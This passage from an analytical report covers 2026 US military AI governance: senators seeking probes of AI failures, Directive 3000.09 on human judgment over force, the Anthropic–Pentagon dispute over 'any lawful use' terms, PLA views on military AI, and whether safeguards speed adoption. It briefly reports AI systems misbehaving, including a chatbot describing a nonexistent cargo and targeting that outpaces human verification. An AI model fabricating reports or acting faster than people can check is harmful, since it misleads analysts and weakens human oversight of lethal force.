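On 16 September the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a bipartisan House of Representatives body that cannot pass legislation, held a hearing on military AI's consequences for human rights and humanitarian protection, as announced in its *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026). Critics at the hearing warned that AI targeting may move faster than people can verify it, as Oliverio (2026) reports in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*.

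Five days later, senior Democratic senators Mark Warner, Jack Reed and Chris Coons asked Hegseth and the Director of National Intelligence to give inspectors general, the government's internal investigators, full access to the records on Minab and on the false report about a Chinese ship. According to Gulf News' *3 US Senators seek probe of US military AI failures*, they wrote that the Pentagon had put faster adoption ahead of governance. They relied on press reports for both cases, so their letter adds no new evidence.

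The Pentagon's current rule on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, last revised in January 2023. It requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". This is looser than requiring a human in the loop, because a commander could exercise judgment by choosing the area and type of target beforehand, then let the weapon find and attack the target alone. Senior officials must approve the development of most autonomous weapons, and later their use. Operator-supervised systems that defend ships or bases against incoming missiles are exempt.

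The directive also requires realistic testing, which would address many of Scharre's concerns about such weapons. But it is department policy, not law, and the Barrier Removal Board can waive non-statutory requirements, so the board could in principle waive parts of the directive. The evidence does not show that it has done so. The deputy secretary can already waive the senior review when the military need is urgent.

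### Anthropic and "any lawful use"

Hegseth's strategy gave the Pentagon 180 days to put "any lawful use" terms into its AI contracts. Under these terms, a supplier could not forbid a use that the law allows. Anthropic, whose model Claude already ran on classified networks, agreed to most military uses but refused to allow mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in February 2026 that current models were not reliable enough to choose and attack targets on their own, and that using them this way would endanger soldiers and civilians. He offered to work with the Pentagon on making them more reliable. On surveillance, he argued that AI can combine scattered, individually harmless data into a detailed picture of anyone's life, and that the law had not caught up.

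Pentagon officials replied that they had no interest in illegal mass surveillance or in weapons that operate without human involvement. They objected to a private company setting the limits on military force, arguing that elected leaders and the law should do that and that a commander cannot depend on a supplier's permission during an operation.

The two sides therefore disagreed more about who should decide what the military may do later than about what it should do in 2026. At the end of February, Hegseth declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label intended mainly for suppliers that a foreign enemy might exploit, and President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. The war with Iran began the next day, while Claude was still running inside Maven. Anthropic sued, and a judge in California temporarily blocked the measures in March. In April, an appeals court in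 Washington declined to suspend a related designation.

The Pentagon has a good case on authority, because if every supplier set its own limits, a change in one company's terms could disable a system in the middle of a war. That would itself be a strategic vulnerability. But a model can still be unreliable in a lawful use, and its developer often knows its weaknesses best. *Governance as a "Blocker"* points out that "any lawful use" terms shift the job of managing the risk to the government. This shift is less reassuring because the division responsible for this work has only three of its ten staff.

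Punishing a supplier for refusing to allow a particular use may also make other suppliers less willing to admit what their models cannot do. The senators called the Pentagon's treatment of the company, which they did not name, "harassment". A contract could instead set a maximum error rate for each use and have an independent team measure the actual rate. The government would still make the final decision, and the supplier would have less reason to rely on a general ban.

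### Chinese military views

China's armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), call their adoption of AI "intelligentization". The Belfer Center reports that China officially added it to the goals for modernising the PLA by 2035. Some Chinese military writers describe a battlefield "singularity", the point at which combat becomes too fast for human decisions. Scharre cites a 2016 article by Chen Hanghui of the Nanjing Army Command College as an example. The idea can be read both as a warning and as a reason to automate before an enemy does.

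Other Chinese authors doubt that the technology is ready. Sam Bresnick's *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (2024), written for CSET, reviews dozens of Chinese-language journal articles. Their authors worried that the PLA lacked good military data, dependable networks and adequate testing, and that an enemy could deceive or attack its AI systems. In 2025 a commentary in PLA Daily, the army's newspaper, argued that AI should support human commanders instead of replacing them.

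The PLA also has a political reason for caution. It serves the Communist Party, whose leaders insist on controlling it, so a weapon that acts without orders threatens the Party's control as well as the mission. But concern about control can also be a reason to adopt AI. Chinese leaders have long complained that some officers cannot judge a situation or make sound decisions in battle, and they may see a decision-support system as a remedy. Such a system could also let headquarters supervise those officers more closely.

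It is hard to tell whether these concerns affect practice. In a 2022 position paper at the United Nations, China called for safety and human control in military AI, but it has not adopted formal principles like the Pentagon's, according to the Belfer Center. Chinese researchers are experimenting with new models. A team at Xi'an Technological University used the Chinese model DeepSeek to generate military simulations, which is a fairly safe use because a mistake in a simulation does not cause a weapon to fire.

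The US National Security Commission on AI expected China and Russia to test their systems less rigorously than the United States before deploying them. That forecast may be right, but it came from a rival. Articles in Chinese journals are also limited as evidence, because they are not orders to the armed forces and their authors may exaggerate problems to win research funding. China publishes nothing comparable to the US Government Accountability Office's review, so outsiders cannot tell how many of its safeguards are unfinished.

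This secrecy worsens the problem of mutual expectations. American planners who cannot see Chinese testing may assume China does none and cut their own, while Chinese planners can read Hegseth's call to remove blockers. In February 2026, both countries declined to join a declaration on military AI that about 35 governments supported at a summit in Spain.

### Do safeguards speed adoption?

The Pentagon's 2022 plan is based on the claim that safeguards speed up adoption, because operators will use a system sooner if they trust it. GAO repeats this argument, and Owen Daniels of CSET told Military Times that responsible AI should be considered the same as "operationally effective AI". If they are right, speed and safety conflict much less.

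The delay calculation shows how strong the effect would have to be. It assumes that everybody uses the new system from the first day, so a year's delay loses 10 units of benefit. If only 60% of operators trust an untested system enough to use it, and the benefit falls in proportion, the delay loses 6 units. Testing is then worthwhile even if an accident would do only 100 units of damage. If 90% use it, the delay loses 9 units, and testing is still not worthwhile for an accident of that size.

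An accident can also slow later adoption. The Dutch benefits office stopped its intensive checks for about five years after the childcare scandal. If an accident halted a military system for that long, the loss would grow by 50 units, and a year of testing would save 9 units instead of 6, still slightly less than the loss from the delay. If the accident's direct loss stayed at 100 units, the halt would have to last almost seven years to justify the full year of testing.

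An older aircraft system offers some support for the claim. Since 2014, American F-16 fighters have carried rule-based software that takes control and pulls the aircraft up if it is about to hit the ground. Pilots had reason to fear that such a program might seize the controls during combat, so its designers put avoiding harm and not interfering with the pilot ahead of preventing collisions. It therefore intervenes only at the last moment. The Air Force credits it with saving at least ten pilots, and these rescues, along with the careful design, have helped to win pilots' trust. But engineers had been testing such systems since the 1980s, and pilots died in avoidable crashes before the software entered service.

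Other evidence suggests that people will adopt AI quickly without waiting for strong safeguards. Pentagon staff took up GenAI.mil within months, although some may have tried it only once. Maven stayed in use after Minab. Soldiers are less free than taxi passengers to refuse a system, since a commander can order them to use it. They may then ignore its warnings or trust it too much, and neither would show up in a count of users.

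Safeguards are therefore more likely to speed adoption where operators can refuse a system and can see its mistakes. A pilot notices when software overrides the controls for no reason, but an analyst may never learn that a chatbot described a cargo that does not exist. Where errors are hidden, better testing may slow adoption at first by revealing faults that users had not suspected.

Hegseth's strategy orders officials to measure how much people use each AI system and how it affects missions. If officials also recorded how thoroughly each system had been tested, these measurements could help settle whether testing affects use six months after delivery. But the strategy ties future funding mainly to the same measurements, which gives managers a reason to increase the number of users. A better test would record how often operators accept correct advice and reject wrong advice.
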